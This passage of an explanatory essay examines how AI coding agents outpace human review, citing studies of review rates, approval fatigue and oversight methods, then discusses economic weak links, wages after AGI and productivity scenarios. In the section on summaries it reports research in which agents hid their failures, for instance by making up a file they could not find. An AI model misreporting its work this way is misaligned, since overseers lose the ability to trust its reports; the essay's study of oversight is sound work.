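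Anthropic was also studying itself. Two of the four authors are economists at the company, which sells the agents and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has an interest in showing that agents are so productive that only people hold them back. Its staff are unusual too. One described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, and in an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic acknowledged that they had early access to the newest tools and worked in a relatively stable field. Other companies may well run fewer agents per employee, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale, since one agent can write about ten times as fast as its user can read.

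### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what another company, a mid-sized software business, did when its reviewers fell behind. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. He measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that another developer normally reviews before they are added. The study uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company took part in the analysis.

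The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. Output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had increased a developer's output by 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI, and one alternative method gives an average gain of only 14%.

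Developers reached the target without cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. But spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which raised the tool's cost per pull request more than tenfold.

The company had also hired more people, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

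| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, even though the percentages fell. The share of pull requests that got a written human comment dropped from 39% to 21%, but the total was 3.1 times as large, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds. Most of that increase came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. To keep the share at 39%, each reviewer would have had to comment on nearly twice as many. The number of pull requests with no human review at all rose roughly ninefold.

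So the company got past the bottleneck largely by skipping human review. He and his colleagues looked for damage and found little. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either human reviewers had caught few serious faults, or AI reviewers caught them instead, or the harm takes longer to appear. A program that nobody on the staff understands may work well until somebody has to change it, and neither measure would detect that within two weeks.

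Among code changes that people reviewed, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than changes of similar size that the same developers had made without AI.

The heaviest users of agents in public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific developers probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", whom the paper treats separately, the review rate fell below 30%. But people reviewed only about half of their work in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can explain at most part of their low rate.

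### From written code to software that people use

If developers write much more code, users should eventually get more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. Many developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately, so comparing AI users with other developers at the same time could miss much of the effect. They therefore matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

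Researchers estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

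Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Those steps can't explain all of it, because the largest drop comes between lines of code and files, before anyone else has reviewed anything. That drop may only mean that AI writes long-winded code. Releases may also have become bigger. If developers make 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases, each release could contain almost twice as many changes, which a count of releases would miss.

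But better releases should attract more users, and Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in four large software marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time to use apps, however good the apps are. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where faster programming could be worth a lot.

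From the way the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort there. That is very low. To see what it implies, suppose that code and human effort have equal weight and that the effort stays the same. If x times as much code arrives, the output of the stage becomes

output = [½x^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3)

times what it was. Twice as much code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, almost everything that fast writing can add comes from the first doubling. The equal weights are only an illustration, and 0.25 isn't independent evidence of a human bottleneck, because the model used to estimate it already assumes that human effort is what holds the later stages back.

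### Ways to read less

A company that can't read everything could read a random sample. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes in a week, ten of them harmful, and a person has time to read 94, about the share an Anthropic engineer could manage. The chance of finding at least one harmful change is 63%, so the sample is a reasonable warning that something is wrong. But on average nine of the ten go unread. Sampling suits faults that are common and cheap to repair. For changes to payments or passwords, where one mistake could be very expensive, a person would do better to read every change.

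Summaries can cover all of the work. To fit 8.5 million tokens into five hours of reading a week, a summary would have to be 85 times shorter than the original, which would easily pass Herbert Simon's test for whether a computer saves attention. The danger is that a summary omits something important. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up a file they couldn't find. The paper suggests checking an agent's account of its work against the log of what it did, and software could do much of that comparison.

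AI reviewers, which reached 84% of pull requests in He's study, can read as fast as other agents write. How much they add depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the people and models they check. If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, 9% get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second review catches nothing the first missed. Two copies of one model probably share more misses than a model and a person do.

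Automatic tests can replace much of the reading when somebody has already defined the right answer. To check a program's translation into another programming language, for example, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. One person would need 424 hours to read a new version of 8.5 million tokens, but a large set of tests might finish in minutes, and an agent could rerun them after every change. A single engineer could then supervise the whole translation, reading mainly the cases where the two versions disagreed.

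Tests check only what somebody thought to test, and they can't measure how easy the code will be to change. Tests that compare a new version with the old one would also carry over the old one's faults. A new product has no old version to compare it with, so people first have to decide what it should do. Mitchell and colleagues mention a study in which even experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

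Companies can also have people make fewer but larger decisions. Suppose an agent asks for permission 60 times a day, and each request takes two minutes, mostly because the person has to remember what the agent was doing, for a total of two hours. If the agent grouped the requests into ten batches that took four minutes each, the total would fall to 40 minutes. But a mistake at the start of a batch can spoil everything after it, and the more work a rejection would waste, the more tempting it is to approve. Mitchell and colleagues favour combining batches with fixed limits on what an agent may do alone. For instance, an agent could read files freely but would have to ask before deleting any.

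### Whether constant approval wears out judgement

These methods save attention, but they rely on people using their remaining attention well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. People who see repeated requests for permission stop paying close attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. Since the agent does the work, its supervisors also get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill to recognise mistakes and their sense of what is going on. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation, where operators become less prepared for rare failures as their machines improve.

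Careless approval can also reinforce itself, because developers often train and evaluate models on how users respond to them. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on their approvals will favour models that sound that way, and mistakes will be harder to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, "oversight saturation", in which review can become reflexive long before anything visibly fails, so a good record is weak evidence that reviewers are still checking the work.

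The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. Research on automation has long shown that people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. The evidence that AI weakens people's skills is newer. It includes early findings of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those findings are weak evidence about whether an engineer will overlook a bug. Much of the evidence on coding agents consists of developers' own accounts of how tedious the work has become.

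The study by He only partly supports the argument. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled, as we would expect if reviewers were tired. But a reviewer who knew that an AI had already checked a change might sensibly approve it without comment. People also wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones, which is hard to explain if they had stopped paying attention.

Planting known errors in the agents' work would help distinguish between the two explanations. If reviewers caught fewer of them late in the day, or after months of approving, their attention or skill would be failing. If reviewers kept catching the errors, the silent approvals would look more like good judgement about where to spend time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, as well as checking whether people take longer over more complicated requests. They warn that managers could misuse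 the results to rate employees, and that reviewers would learn to score well on the measures instead of doing the job well.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only offers results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Supervisors might learn which requests deserve attention, and companies might stop asking for approvals that nobody reads. Mitchell and colleagues' stronger reply is that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they behave. A supervisor who has worked out where one model tends to fail may have to start again with the next.

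Proposed remedies include regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI, all of which take time from people whose attention is already scarce. A ten-minute break every hour takes up a sixth of a reviewer's time. To catch as many mistakes as before, the reviewer would have to catch a fifth more per minute in the remaining fifty minutes.

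## A whole economy with steps left at human speed

A company whose reviewers can't keep up with its agents can hire more reviewers, but a whole economy has a limited number of people. If fast minds made most work cheap but left a few steps to people, total output and the pay of the people doing those steps would depend on how well the cheap work could substitute for human work.

### Why growth follows the slow tasks

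Suppose a service has ten steps, each taking a person an hour and costing $50, so a customer pays $500. Machines then take over nine of the steps and do them instantly for almost nothing. The service now takes an hour and costs about $50. Better machines for those nine steps would barely lower the price further, because the human step, which used to be 10% of the cost, is now nearly all of it.

The table shows how this happens if the cost of the nine machine steps halves every year.

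| Year | Nine machine steps | Human step | Human step's share of the cost | Extra services the same money buys a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 | $50 | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | $112.50 | $50 | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | $14 | $50 | 78% | 12% |
| 10 | $0.44 | $50 | 99% | 0.4% |

The machines improve as fast in the tenth year as in the first, but growth has almost stopped because nearly all the money goes to the step that didn't speed up.

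Economists call such a step a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy with the kind of formula that Tadepalli used for an AI laboratory, again with σ below 1. If every task except one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in 2019. They concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

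Computers offer some evidence for weak links. They have become vastly cheaper since 1985 and have spread to almost every workplace, yet income from computers has stayed at only about 2% to 3% of GDP, according to a chart by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). He considers this consistent with weak links, but the share would also stay flat if σ were exactly 1.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much American growth since 1950 came from automation. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had improved as much but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been 87% lower. By that estimate, making a fast mind faster at work it already does would add much less than enabling it to do something new. The figures are preliminary and depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks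 machines took over in each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones likewise argues that growth can't accelerate until machines do the vast majority of these tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives his medium-term expectation in its title.

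Others expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones and Tonetti. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says economists forecast much less growth than AI researchers and executives largely because economists take weak links more seriously. Seventy years of data can show how weak links slowed earlier machines but are a poor guide to how quickly a general digital mind would learn the remaining tasks.

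### What an hour of human attention is worth

Suppose ten people each used to do one step of the ten-step service. If all ten can do the remaining human step, the firm can serve ten times as many customers without a worker shortage forcing it to raise wages. If only one is qualified, the firm can't serve any more customers than before, although nine steps are now free. The customers who used to pay $500 will still pay it, so the qualified person can charge up to $500 an hour instead of $50.

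That price lasts only until other people qualify or a machine can do the step. Charles Jones gives radiologists as an example of workers whose wages can stay high while AI does part of their job, though he adds "at least for a while".

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if machines can eventually do every kind of work. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

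X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute assigned to that kind of work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount of bottleneck work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, without becoming enormously expensive. It may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

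Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still do it alongside them. If people alone did some kind of bottleneck work, their fixed output would hold back the growing economy, and the price of that work would rise until using compute for it was worthwhile. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, because so many are available for it that they cost less than the compute that could replace them.

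If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is now the whole supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, more compute makes people more productive, because the economy needs both. After AGI, people add to the total as extra computers would. A worker earns A times the α of the most compute-intensive task they can do. People in supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than that, since otherwise machines would do it.

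Labour's share of income can't exceed H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By those figures, the computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If compute doubled every year, computers would match eight billion brains in 16 to 23 years, and labour's share would then be at most half. Ten years later it would be at most 0.1%.

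Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to check a contract, and an AI model can do it equally well by writing a million tokens. At standard speed, GPT-6.1 Sol costs roughly $10 per million tokens and would take more than six hours, so a client who can wait that long doesn't need to pay the lawyer more than $10. A client who needs the answer within an hour would need the Ultrafast service, which takes 48 minutes and costs six times as much, so the lawyer could charge that client up to $60. A lawyer who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would stop checking contracts. If compute became ten times cheaper, the two limits would fall to $1 and $6.

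Wages don't fall towards zero in Restrepo's model, because the price of compute settles at the value of what it can produce. Workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. To show this, he imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI, where they could produce as much as they used to. An efficient economy would move them there if they produced less in the AGI economy, so their combined wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as before.

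Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even with AGI, and Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if workers in the separate zone have to compete with the AGI economy for such resources. He replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that helps only workers who own some of those resources. Thompson and colleagues also point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with no automation doesn't show that workers would be better off than they are today. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay people less than they contribute.

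Individual workers can lose a lot even if total wages rise. If AI progress limits automation, pay for the person who charged $500 an hour for the last human step could drop to the cost of compute as soon as a machine can do it. If compute is the limit instead, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually, because machines take over a task only once there is enough compute to make it worthwhile.

### Which human steps competition would remove

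A firm may keep people in a process because machines can't do the work well or cheaply enough. Competition would probably remove this reason first, since any firm that found a cheaper machine could undercut its rivals, but that could still take a long time. Anthropic estimates that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete on cost in only 0.3% of them. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimates that people will remain worth employing for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. Twenty years of halving would make automation a million times cheaper, so the estimate can be true only of tasks where automation now costs vastly more than a person.

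Customers sometimes want a person to do the work. A machine that ran faster than any athlete wouldn't replace one, because spectators care about human effort. Competition doesn't change this, because a firm that replaced its athletes with machines would be selling a different product. Restrepo doubts that many services are like this. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists and was always available, or would keep sick children from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but not for sport or live music.

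If people always spent, say, 5% of their income on human company and performance, labour's share of all income couldn't fall below 5%. If the economy became ten times as rich and the number of people doing this work stayed the same, an hour of their time would earn ten times as much. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more on health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, a shift that Restrepo's model leaves out.

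The law may also require a person to do some steps. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation could keep people employed in research even after AI could do it equally well at the same cost. Competition within a country can't remove a requirement that binds every firm, though firms can lobby against it or move the work abroad. But competition can turn the requirement into a formality. If a doctor must approve every prescription but no rule sets a minimum time for each review, a clinic whose doctor approves 60 an hour will have lower costs than one whose doctor reads each file.

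Finally, owners may want to stay in control. How long they can do so and remain competitive depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose one firm lets AI make 24 decisions a day, while its rival's owner checks every decision and has time for only one a day. If one decision in a thousand would bankrupt a firm, and the owner would catch it, the unsupervised firm will fail after about six weeks on average. If the figure is one in a million, it will last 114 years on average, long enough to drive the careful firm out of business. Competition therefore preserves human control only when ruinous decisions are common. Owners who gave up control could still live on their capital, as Hanson expects humans to do in an economy of ems.

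### Estimates for the next few years

Anthropic (2026) estimated in January how much its models could raise American productivity. It used a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million records of businesses using its models through its API, which lets other software connect to them. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. Anthropic then weighted the time savings by wages and spread the total over ten years.

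| Added productivity growth, percentage points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustments | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottleneck tasks, σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Accounting for AI failures lowers Anthropic's Claude.ai estimate by 0.6 points, but by only 0.1 points if the estimate already allows for bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who spends most of the day in a classroom gains little from faster lesson planning, even if the AI never gets a plan wrong.

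Anthropic may overstate the bottlenecks, because its calculation leaves out the possibility that workers move the time they save to slower tasks. With σ at 0.5, its formula for each occupation is the same as Amdahl's law. If AI does half of someone's work ten times faster, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.8. If the person spends the saved time where it helps most, the speed-up is 2.3 with the same σ. If AI did its half instantly, the two figures would be 2 and 4, and 4 is also the human limit on an AI laboratory that can automate half its tasks.

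The choice of tasks matters even more. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in its sample and assumed no gain on the rest. Including rarer tasks would raise the unadjusted estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. The data come from November 2025, so they leave out models released since.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, follows three scenarios to 2030. It also sets σ at 0.5. It assumes that AI can do only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and has no direct effect on jobs such as construction.

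In the modest scenario, AI makes GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise. In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks and firms use it for 40% of that work, so it does 12% of all work. Each of those tasks becomes about a third cheaper, and GDP is 8.3% higher. Wages would be 5.5% higher if firms could get all the machines they wanted at the usual price. Because machines are scarce, their owners take much of the gain, and wages rise by only 1.9%.

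In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. It creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it takes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). GDP is 32% higher and grows 15% a year, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, but everyone else earns 34% more, because demand rises for work that AI can't do. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts unemployment at nearly 12%, compared with 4.6% in the substantial scenario.

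Faster research adds very little by 2030 in any scenario. Even in the extreme one, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. The effect is small because research gets the same share of GDP in the model with or without AI, and the extra ideas take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

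In the standard growth models that Korinek and colleagues describe, firms can always build more machines but can't build more people, so in the long run workers receive all the gains from higher productivity. In Restrepo's model, compute can also replace people, and almost all income goes to its owners. Long-run wages therefore depend on whether machines remain unable to do some necessary work. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could bring machines into the jobs where wages rise by 34% in their extreme scenario.
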